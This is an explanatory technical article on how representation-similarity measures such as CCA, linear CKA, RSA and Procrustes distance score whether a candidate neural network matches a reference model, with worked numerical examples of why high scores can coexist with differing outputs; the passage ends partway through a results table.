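# How reliably representation-similarity measures show that a model matches a reference model

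## What does it mean for one model to match another?

Representation-similarity measures compare the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and return one number. Researchers developed them mostly to study how networks learn. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists 36 of them. The measures can also be used to check a candidate model that is supposed to match a reference model whose behaviour someone knows or has approved. A high score then looks like evidence that the candidate will behave as the reference does.

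Such evidence would be useful in at least three situations. A customer who pays for a named model through an online interface may want to detect whether the provider is secretly serving a cheaper one, a practice that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. A company that has compressed or retrained a model may want to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. A hospital or regulator may have to decide whether to approve a model because it resembles one that has already passed its tests.

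### Layers, activations and the readout

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, often called neurons. A unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights, adds the results, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights.

A layer's representation is a table of all its activations on a fixed set of inputs, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. For example, a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units give a table of 1,000 by 512. In symbols, if X holds the inputs and f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers, the representation at layer l is R = fₗ(…f₂(f₁(X))…).

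The readout is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and it turns that layer's activations into an output. An image classifier outputs a score for each class, often a probability, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

### Four claims, from identical weights to equal accuracy

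In the strictest sense, two models match if their weights are identical. Anyone with both files can easily check this by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that in practice coincide only when two files are the same bit for bit. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, loaded one model from a public mirror whose weight files had the same hashes as the official release. Identical weights guarantee identical outputs only if the rest of the computation is also the same, including the arithmetic. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran the same formulas from PyTorch, a widely used software library, on a CPU and a GPU, and 27% of the values differed in at least one bit. Most people don't need identical weights, since different weights can compute the same function. For example,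 reordering the units of a hidden layer and adjusting the order of the next layer's weights to fit changes the file without changing the function.

A weaker claim is that two models give the same output on every possible input, whatever their weights. For classifiers, the usual version is top-1 equivalence, which *CEG4N* (2022) defines as both models giving their highest score to the same class on every input. Another version, ε-equivalence, requires the numerical outputs to stay within some small ε of each other on every input. One counterexample refutes either claim, but no number of passed tests proves it. For networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024)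 shows the same for top-1 equivalence. This means that no known algorithm settles every such case in a time that stays manageable as the networks grow.

A weaker claim is that the two models' outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other on a stated distribution of inputs. For example, their top answers might differ on no more than 1% of the questions customers send. Anyone making this claim has to specify a measure of difference, a limit and a source of inputs. One can then test the claim on a random sample from that source, but it does not extend to inputs from anywhere else.

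The weakest claim is equal accuracy, meaning that both models get the same share of answers right on a labelled test set. It follows from the stronger claims. If two models give different answers on at most 1% of a test set, their accuracies on it differ by at most one percentage point. Models with nearly the same output probabilities also seem to have the same accuracy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models and found that accuracy stayed at its original level as long as the output probabilities barely changed. But equal accuracy does not imply that two models give the same answers or have similar output probabilities.

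### Measuring how far outputs differ

The simplest output measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers. Industry often uses the word churn for it. With N inputs, and with oᵢ and o′ᵢ for the two models' scores on input i,

disagreement = (1/N) × the number of inputs i for which arg max oᵢ ≠ arg max o′ᵢ.

This takes no account of confidence. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does. If the reference model gives answer v the probability p(v) and the candidate gives it q(v), then

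KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all answers v.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise positive. It is not symmetric. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

For a whole test set, one averages either quantity over the inputs.

Disagreement can rank two changes in the opposite order from KL and JSD. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference puts 51% on "yes" while the candidate puts 49%. The answer changes, so the input counts as a full disagreement, but KL is only 0.0008 and JSD about 0.0002 (with natural logarithms). If the reference instead puts 99% on "yes" and the candidate 60%, both answer "yes" and there is no disagreement, but KL is 0.46 (1.18 with the two models swapped) and JSD is 0.14. Which change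 matters more depends on whether the user acts on the answer or on the probability.

Reports on compressed language models usually give KL, but the same KL can correspond to different rates of changed predictions, depending on the model and text. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured how often the most probable next token changed. That rate stayed close to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities; the median ratio was 1.05. A small shift in a model's scores changes the gap between its two leading tokens in proportion to the shift, but changes KL in proportion to the square of the shift, so the rate of changed predictions grows roughly as the square root of KL. The multiplier on that square root varied fourfold across models and texts. Felicio also compared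 pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, keeping pairs whose rates of changed predictions differed by at least 10%. The method with the lower KL changed more predictions in 11% of cases, while the method with the lower total variation did so in 1%.

Computed KL divergence can also be inaccurate when two distributions are nearly identical, which is the case that matters for showing a match. Standard code computes KL by subtracting nearly equal numbers, so the rounding error can be larger than the true value. Yang and colleagues give the example of two exponential distributions with rates 1 and 1.0001. The true divergence is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but PyTorch's formula returns exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In other cases it returns a negative number, which is impossible for a true KL. A reported zero is therefore weak evidence that two output distributions are the same.

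### Why equal accuracy is weak

Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 inputs right can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to 200 of them. They never disagree if they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 inputs. If they have no errors in common, each fails on 100 inputs that the other gets right, so they disagree on 20% of the total. Klabunde and colleagues explain that, in general, two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on anything from |e₁ − e₂| of the inputs up to e₁ + e₂ (or all of them, if that sum exceeds 1). Less accurate models can therefore differ more. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) give a similar range for shared successes in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If both models have accuracy α, the share of inputs that both get right can lie anywhere between max(0, 2α − 1) and α, which is 20% to 60% when accuracy is 60%.

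Real models need not come near these limits, but the gap is large in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmark tasks. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. Accuracy changed by only 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by roughly a further 20–40%.

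The gains and losses cancel even though a disturbance has more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In one 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, 13.2% of the originally wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) shows that if a copy flips V of N answers between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those flips are improvements, its score changes by V(2f − 1)/N. With 100 flips in 1,000 questions and f at one half, the score stays the same.

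*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two separately trained models can disagree often even when they learn from the same dataset, because training involves chance. In one case in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), two models with nearly the same accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 17% of the individuals.

Accuracy can still be a good measure of quality, and Dutta and colleagues concede that it may be enough when the intended task closely resembles the benchmark. But they argue that a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so one should measure how much it differs from the original rather than how competent it is.

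### Functional and representational similarity

All the measures so far concern functional similarity, which is how alike two models' outputs are on given inputs. Representational similarity is how alike their internal activations are, according to a chosen measure. Klabunde and colleagues group measures of both kinds into families in their survey.

| Kind | Family | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
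| Functional | Performance | One score per model, such as accuracy |
| Functional | Hard predictions | The answers chosen |
| Functional | Soft predictions | The probabilities behind the answers |
| Functional | Gradients and adversarial examples | How the outputs react to small changes in the input |
| Functional | Stitching | Performance when one model's early layers feed the other's later layers |
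| Representational | Canonical correlation | Weighted combinations of units that vary together across the two tables |
| Representational | Alignment | The difference that remains after fitting one table to the other |
| Representational | Similarity matrices | How alike each pair of inputs is within each table |
| Representational | Neighbours | Which inputs lie closest to which |
| Representational | Topology | The shape of the cloud of inputs, such as its holes |
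| Representational | Descriptive statistics | Summary figures for each table on its own |

Measures that compare outputs differ from measures that compare representations because outputs have fixed meanings and hidden units do not. If column 3 of the output stands for "cat" in one classifier, it stands for "cat" in the other, so one can compare the columns directly. Column 3 of a hidden layer has no such counterpart, since training could have put the same feature in any column or spread it over many. A representational measure must therefore ignore some changes, such as a reordering of the columns. The changes that don't affect its score are called its invariances. An output measure should not ignore column order because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, it would then treat two models as equivalent even if they put 100% of their confidence on different classes.

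How functional and representational similarity relate depends on how strictly we define them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other adds no information about the right answer. It defines them as representationally similar if, given either one, the other adds no information about the input. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines, because representations that preserve the same information about the input also preserve the same information about anything that can be worked out from it. The reverse is not true, since one image classifier may keep track of the background colour and another discard it, even though both label every dog correctly.

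That result is encouraging, but it concerns what a perfect readout could extract, and a candidate model's actual readout may not be perfect. Two models with identical representations at some layer will give opposite answers if one model's readout swaps the labels. Practical similarity scores also don't measure all the information a representation carries about the input.

### Why look inside at all?

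Comparing outputs alone can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Random sampling works well enough for claims about a stated distribution of inputs, but it is much less useful for checking unusual inputs or detecting a copy that differs from the original only when a rare phrase appears. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high output similarity on one set of inputs may only reflect that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences.

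Comparing two models' internal activations gives more data per input than comparing their outputs. A ten-class classifier returns ten numbers, while one of its hidden layers may hold thousands. The hope is that two models whose activations agree in such detail are doing the same computation, and will therefore also agree on inputs that were not tested. This inference needs its own support, because the activations also come from a finite set of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a large difference in outputs should appear as a difference in representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for it, but that one cannot generally expect scores for output similarity and representational similarity to correlate.

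### False acceptance and false rejection

A test for a match makes a false acceptance if it declares a match when the behaviours differ by more than the user allows, and a false rejection if it declares a mismatch when they agree within that tolerance. Whether a result is an error therefore depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a company will tolerate changes in 5% of answers. An accuracy test would falsely accept a copy with unchanged accuracy but 13% of its answers flipped. A comparison of file hashes would falsely reject a copy that differed only in the order of its hidden units.

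Who is harmed by an error depends on how the comparison is used. In an audit of a commercial provider, a false rejection means accusing an honest company, and a false acceptance leaves customers paying for a model they are not getting. Customers usually cannot see activations; *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes users who get text and, at best, limited extras such as the probabilities of the top five tokens. For an altered copy, a false rejection wastes a usable model, while a false acceptance lets unexamined changes through. In medicine, false acceptance is probably worse. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that conflicting predictions from equally valid models for the same patient can lead to inconsistent treatment and harm.

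## How do the main measures turn activations into a score?

Every measure starts from two tables of activations, R from the reference model and C from the candidate. Both models receive the same N inputs, and row i of each table holds the activations for input i. The tables may have different numbers of columns. The measures differ mainly in which changes to the columns they ignore.

In the following example, each model has two units and there are four inputs.

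| Input | Reference R | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The candidate's first unit always has three times the activation of the reference's first unit. If the candidate's next layer gives that unit a third of the weight that the reference's next layer does, the difference cancels and the two models can have identical outputs. Even so, the scores for this pair range from 1.00 under CCA to 0.32 under one common form of RSA.

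### Preparing the tables

Most measures first centre each column by subtracting the unit's average over the inputs, so a constant shift in a unit's activation doesn't affect the score. The columns in the example already average zero. Some measures also divide each table by its overall size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, these sizes are ‖R‖ = 2 and ‖C‖ = √20, or about 4.47.

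Some layers do not produce a single row per input, so two people can apply the same formula to the same two models and get different scores depending on how they arrange the activations. A convolutional layer in an image network produces a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Flattening the grid turns every combination of position and channel into a column. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that measures which ignore rotations then give a perfect score when comparing a representation with a copy whose positions are scrambled. Their alternative makes each position a separate row and allows rotations of the channels only. With text, one must choose which token's activations to use. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 measures, use both the token that feeds the final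 classifier and an average over all tokens.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, looks for a weighted sum of R's columns and a weighted sum of C's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower table has no directions left. The i-th canonical correlation is

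ρᵢ = max corr(Rwᵢ, Cvᵢ),

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights, and Rwᵢ and Cvᵢ must be uncorrelated with all the earlier sums from their own tables. The usual score is the mean of the p correlations, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p, where p is the number of columns in the narrower table. Some papers average the squares instead.

In the example, R's first unit correlates perfectly with C's first unit, because tripling a variable does not change its correlations. The second units are identical. Both canonical correlations are 1, so the score is 1.00. The score would also be 1.00 for any C = RA where A is an invertible matrix, because every weighted sum of R's columns is also a weighted sum of C's columns.

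CCA in effect first rescales each table so that its activations vary equally in all directions. A direction that contains only faint noise then counts as much as the one that carries most of the variation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) describes two variants that other researchers designed to reduce this problem.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Maithra Raghu and colleagues in 2017, applies principal component analysis to each table, keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to explain a set share of the variance (usually 99%), and runs CCA on those. In the example, the candidate's second direction holds 2/20, or 10%, of its variance, so SVCCA keeps it and the score stays at 1.00. If the stretch were tenfold, that direction would hold 2/202, just under 1%, and SVCCA would drop it. The score would still be 1.00, but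 it would be computed from the candidate's first direction alone. The candidate's second unit could then be unrelated to the reference without lowering the score, as long as its variance stayed that small.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Ari Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, rⱼ⟩|.

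Here hᵢ = Rwᵢ is the i-th weighted sum, rⱼ is the j-th column of R, and ⟨hᵢ, rⱼ⟩ is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity in R's units. The weights come from only one of the two tables, so swapping the models can change the score. In the example both correlations are 1, so the weighted mean is 1.00 whatever the weights.

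### Linear regression

A simpler approach is to predict one table from the other. The score is the share of R's variance that the best linear prediction from C explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖R − CB‖² / ‖R‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices B. In the example, B divides the first column by three, the prediction is perfect and R² is 1.00.

The score depends on the direction of prediction. If the candidate had lost its second unit, it would explain only half of the reference's variance, for an R² of 0.50, but the reference would still predict the candidate perfectly. When the reference is the standard, predicting the reference from the candidate makes more sense because the score then falls if the candidate has lost information. The score does not fall if the candidate has added information, although that can also change its outputs.

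### Linear CKA, step by step

CCA and regression relate the units of one model to the units of another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares inputs with each other within each model, then measures how similarly the two models arrange them. CKA existed before Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing neural networks in 2019, and its linear form is the same as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes linear CKA as the field's preferred measure in the years after 2019.

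After centring the columns, one computes the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives each model a square table with N rows and N columns, its Gram matrix:

K = RRᵀ for the reference and L = CCᵀ for the candidate,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The entry Kᵢⱼ is large and positive if inputs i and j produce strong activations in the same direction, negative if the activations point in opposite directions, and zero if they are at right angles. In the example, K and L are

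| | K: input 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | L: input 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The next step multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of L and adds up the products. Four products equal 9, four equal 1 and the rest are zero, which makes 40. Divided by (N − 1)², this is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that its inventors proposed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general formula is

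HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)², with H = I − (1/N)11ᵀ.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. This makes no difference here because the columns of R and C were already centred. In the example, HSIC(K, L) = 40/9.

HSIC grows when either model's activations grow, so the last step divides by the values that each model gets when compared with itself:

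CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √[HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)].

The squared entries of K sum to 8 and those of L to 328. The factors of 9 cancel, so CKA = 40/√(8 × 328) = 40/51.2 = 0.78. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that the score essentially measures the angle between the two Gram matrices. More exactly, it is the cosine of that angle, with each matrix treated as a single long list of numbers.

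There is a shortcut that avoids the Gram matrices and is cheaper when there are more inputs than units:

linear CKA = ‖CᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖CᵀC‖).

In the example, CᵀR has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is again 36 + 4 = 40, with 36 coming from the first axis. This imbalance is typical of linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA works like CCA with squared correlations, except that each direction counts in proportion to the variance it explains, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score.

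Copying a unit has the same effect as stretching it. If the candidate had nine copies of the first unit at its original strength, L would be the same matrix and CKA would again be 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves in general that rescaling or duplicating units changes how much each component counts in linear CKA.

CKA can replace the dot product with another kernel, meaning a measure of likeness between inputs. The most common alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations and σ sets how quickly likeness falls with distance. With a small σ, the score depends mostly on which inputs are close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel gave results similar to the linear version in most of their experiments. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that ordinary CKA can come out too high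 when there are few inputs, so there is also an unbiased version.

### RSA

Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models. *Representational geometry* explains that its main attraction is that nobody has to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which unit in the other. For each system, one calculates how far apart every pair of inputs is, and then correlates the two lists of distances. Four inputs make six pairs:

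| Pair of inputs | Distance in R | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The four other pairs | 1.41 | 3.16 |

In the reference model, pairs 1–2 and 3–4 have the same distance, which is larger than that of any other pair. In the candidate, 1–2 is the most distant pair and 3–4 is the closest. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances is 0.32.

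RSA is a family of measures that can give different scores. For the same pair, correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves (Spearman correlation) gives a score of exactly zero. Pearson correlation with squared distances gives 0.45. Subtracting the row and column averages from the full tables of squared distances, then taking the cosine between the tables, gives 0.78, the same as linear CKA. The scores match because centring a table of squared distances in this way gives the centred Gram matrix multiplied by −2. A reported RSA score therefore means little unless the report also gives the distance measure and the type of correlation.

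The choice of distance also determines whether rotating a representation can change an RSA score. Rotation does not change the straight-line (Euclidean) distances between inputs. But the original 2008 version of RSA, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, compares two inputs by correlating their activations across units, and rotation can change that correlation.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance fits one table onto the other as closely as possible using only rotations and reflections, and measures what is left:

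d(R, C) = min ‖R − CQ‖ = √(‖R‖² + ‖C‖² − 2 nuc(RᵀC)),

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The term nuc(RᵀC), the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. The best Q comes directly from the singular value decomposition RᵀC = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and U and V are rotations or reflections: it is Q = VUᵀ. No trial and error is needed.

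In the example, the distance is smallest with no rotation. The tables then differ by 2 in two entries, so the distance is √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83. The formula gives the same result. The singular values of RᵀC are 6 and 2, which sum to 8, so the squared distance is 4 + 20 − 2 × 8 = 8.

This version depends on the scale of the activations. If all of the candidate's activations were exactly three times the reference's, the distance would be 4 even though the arrangement of the inputs was the same. Dividing each table by its size first removes that effect and leads to a similarity between 0 and 1:

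Procrustes similarity = nuc(RᵀC) / (‖R‖ × ‖C‖).

For the stretched pair, Procrustes similarity is 8/(2 × 4.47) = 0.89. Papers may instead report the distance between the rescaled tables (0.46 here) or an angle (26.6°), so readers need to check which of the three a threshold refers to. CKA gives the pair a lower score, 0.78, because it squares the singular values, which raises the first axis's share of the numerator from 6/8 in Procrustes similarity to 36/40.

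If the two layers have different widths, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the measure is still a proper distance after this padding. Allowing Q only to reorder the units makes the test stricter. Williams and colleagues call this the most stringent notion of similarity, since it requires a one-to-one match between neurons.

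### What each measure ignores

In the table below, PWCCA takes its weights from the reference, regression predicts the reference from the candidate, and RSA uses Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. "Yes" means that the change doesn't affect the score, whichever model is changed.

| Measure | Order of units | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Stretched example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
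| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | Yes | In the candidate only | Yes | In the candidate only | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the candidate only | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.89 |
| Procrustes, not rescaled | Yes | Yes | No | No | distance 2.83 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.78 |
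| RSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.32 |

Each PWCCA weight is a sum over all the units, so it does not depend on their order. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to unit order, but this seems to be a mistake.

Each "yes" is a decision to ignore one kind of difference. Ignoring the order of the units is the least controversial, but researchers disagree about ignoring invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure to ignore these maps because the next layer can always undo them, as in the stretched example. Kornblith and colleagues object that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank (one whose rows are linearly independent), however different they are. They also argue that how much the activations vary along each direction carries information, because networks that start from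 different random weights develop similar directions of large variation, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along those directions first.

A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units must also ignore every invertible linear map. This is because any such map is a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection.

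Kornblith and colleagues' second argument is about what networks learn, and it has less force when the aim is to predict whether two models will behave alike. That depends on whether the candidate's readout compensates for the change, and none of these formulas includes the readout. CKA's 0.78 is too low if the candidate's next layer divides the first unit by three, because the outputs are then identical. If the candidate still has the reference's next layer, its outputs may well differ, and CCA's 1.00 is too high. Reordering the units can also change the outputs when the next layer stays the same, but every measure in the table ignores reordering.

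### Comparing models through a third model

Often nobody compares a candidate with the original reference directly. A company might compare version 3 of a model with version 2, having already compared version 2 with version 1. It is natural to assume that if both steps were small, the total change is small too. That assumption is safe only if the measure satisfies the triangle inequality:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

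A metric satisfies the triangle inequality, is symmetric (it gives the same value in both directions), and is zero only when two representations are the same apart from the changes it ignores. Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance is a metric, both in its original form and as an angle. Linear regression does not give a metric because it is not symmetric. CCA, RSA and CKA are symmetric, but the dissimilarities that people usually derive from them, such as 1 − CKA, violate the triangle inequality.

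Adding a third model to the example shows the problem. Model A stretches the second axis threefold, model B is the original reference, and model C stretches the first axis threefold. CKA is 0.78 between A and B and also between B and C, so each pair has a dissimilarity of 0.22. A and C have a CKA of 72/328 = 0.22, so their dissimilarity is 0.78, which exceeds the maximum of 0.44 one would expect from adding the other two dissimilarities.

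CKA is a cosine, and cosines don't add up the way angles do. A CKA of 0.78 is an angle of 38.7°, and two such steps make 77.3°, whose cosine is 0.22. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend converting CKA to an angle with the arccosine, which makes it a true metric. The same correction works for mean CCA.

The conversion also shows that high CKA scores between successive models guarantee little about the similarity of the first and last. If two successive comparisons both give a CKA of s, and s is at least 0.71, the CKA between the first and last models can be as low as 2s² − 1. Two comparisons at 0.90 therefore guarantee only 0.62, three guarantee only 0.22, and four guarantee nothing. To guarantee 0.90 after two comparisons, both would have to score at least 0.975.

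Such violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random pairs from a collection of image networks and measured dissimilarity as one minus Procrustes similarity, without the arccosine. About 10% of the pairs violated the triangle inequality with at least one third network. With rank-based RSA on 48 regions of the mouse brain, 14 of 1,128 pairs did. They did not count violations for CKA. They expected violations to be more likely when many representations are very similar, because the arccosine curves most sharply near a score of 1. Successive versions of one model are likely to score in that range, so comparing each new version with the original reference is safer.

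## Why can two models with a near-perfect score behave differently?

A candidate model can score high and still behave differently from the reference, even on the inputs used for the comparison. The score may leave out a difference between the readouts, give almost no weight to the activity that determines the answer, or come from a layer before the models diverge. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Almudévar and Ortega, which concerns the best possible readout rather than the one the candidate has.

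### The score leaves out the readout

In most classifiers, the readout after the last hidden layer is a single matrix of weights. Call it W in the reference model and V in the candidate. Leaving aside constant terms, the models' outputs on the comparison inputs are then RW and CV. Let Q be the rotation or reflection that best fits C to R, as in Procrustes distance. Subtracting CQW from the difference in outputs and adding it back gives

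RW − CV = (R − CQ)W + C(QW − V).

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Multiplying by W can enlarge a table by at most ‖W‖op, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Therefore

‖RW − CV‖ ≤ ‖R − CQ‖ × ‖W‖op + ‖C(QW − V)‖.

The first term contains the Procrustes distance. The second depends on whether the candidate's readout produces the same outputs from the candidate's activations as the reference's readout would produce from those activations after the same rotation. No score computed from R and C alone can measure this, because neither table contains W or V. If someone retrains only a model's final layer, the new model scores 1.00 against the old one at every hidden layer, however much its answers change.

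Suppose the candidate's activations are identical to the reference's on the four inputs from the stretched example. The reference adds its two units and answers "yes" if the total is positive, so W = (1, 1) and its outputs are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The candidate subtracts the second unit from the first, so V = (1, −1) and its outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every measure gives a perfect score, but the models disagree on inputs 3 and 4. The first term of the bound is zero and the second is √8, or about 2.83, which is exactly the distance between the two sets of outputs.

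False acceptance also occurs when the readout fails to undo a change that the measure ignores. Suppose the candidate keeps W = (1, 1), but its second unit is 2 higher on every input. Its outputs become 3, 1, 3 and 1, so it always answers "yes". Centring the columns removes the shift, so the scores stay perfect.

If both models have the same readout (V = W), which is common when one is a copy of the other, it is better not to rotate. The second term then disappears, and the output difference is at most ‖R − C‖ × ‖W‖op. This bound requires the raw activations, without centring or rescaling.

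The first term can matter even when the Procrustes similarity is high. If both tables have size 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2s, where s is the similarity, so a similarity of 0.995 leaves a distance of 0.1, or 10% of the size of the activations. The effect of this difference depends on how strongly W amplifies it and how close the decisions are. An answer cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than √2 times the size of the change in that input's outputs, but it may change if the lead is smaller.

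The same reasoning works when several non-linear layers follow the compared layer, but the largest factor by which the whole readout can magnify a difference in activations replaces ‖W‖op. That factor can be as large as the product of the individual layers' factors, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### Which readout do the scores describe?

The common scores do have a connection to readouts, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show. They choose a target, which is a list z of one number per input, and fit the best linear readout of that target to each model separately. For linear CKA, the best readout is the w that maximises

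zᵀRw/N − (b/2)‖w‖²,

which is the match with the target minus a penalty on large weights (b sets how heavy the penalty is). The solution is w = Rᵀz/(bN). Its output Rw is therefore proportional to Kz, where K is the reference's Gram matrix. The candidate's fitted output is likewise proportional to Lz.

The dot product of these two outputs measures how well they agree. Its average over random targets with uncorrelated entries of equal variance is proportional to tr(KL), and therefore to HSIC, so the usual normalisation gives linear CKA. If the penalty applies to large outputs instead of large weights, the same steps give CCA with squared correlations.

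Linear CKA is therefore an average over many hypothetical tasks, with a new readout fitted to each model for every task. It gives no special weight to the task the models actually perform and doesn't use their actual readouts. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about neuroscience: RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance concern what a linear readout can extract, and were not designed to show that two systems work by the same mechanism.

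Harvey and colleagues also prove that when the Procrustes distance between two suitably rescaled tables is small, the readouts fitted to them are close on average. If both tables have size 1 and the distance is 0.1, the average squared difference between the fitted outputs is at most 0.02, out of a possible 2. Readouts can also be close on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the differences are spread over many directions, so Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. But the guarantee is only an average over tasks, so the outputs may differ more on the task that matters.

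### The deciding direction may have little variance

In the next example, the reference model's first and second units have variances of 100 and 1, and the candidate model's second unit is dead.

| Input | Reference R | Candidate C | Reference's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | Yes |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | No |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | Yes |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | No |

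The reference's answer depends only on its second unit. The candidate has the same activations for inputs 1 and 2, and likewise for inputs 3 and 4. Any readout, even a retrained one, must therefore give the same answer to both inputs in a pair, so the candidate agrees with the reference on exactly half of the inputs.

Linear CKA hardly changes. It squares the variances, so the reference's two directions count as 100² and 1²:

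CKA = (100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 100/√10,001 ≈ 0.99995.

Procrustes similarity uses the variances without squaring them:

Procrustes similarity = 100 / √(101 × 100) ≈ 0.995.

Mean CCA gives both directions equal weight. One correlation is 1 and the other is 0, so the mean is 0.5.

| Measure | Score after losing the second unit |
|---|---|
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 1.00 |
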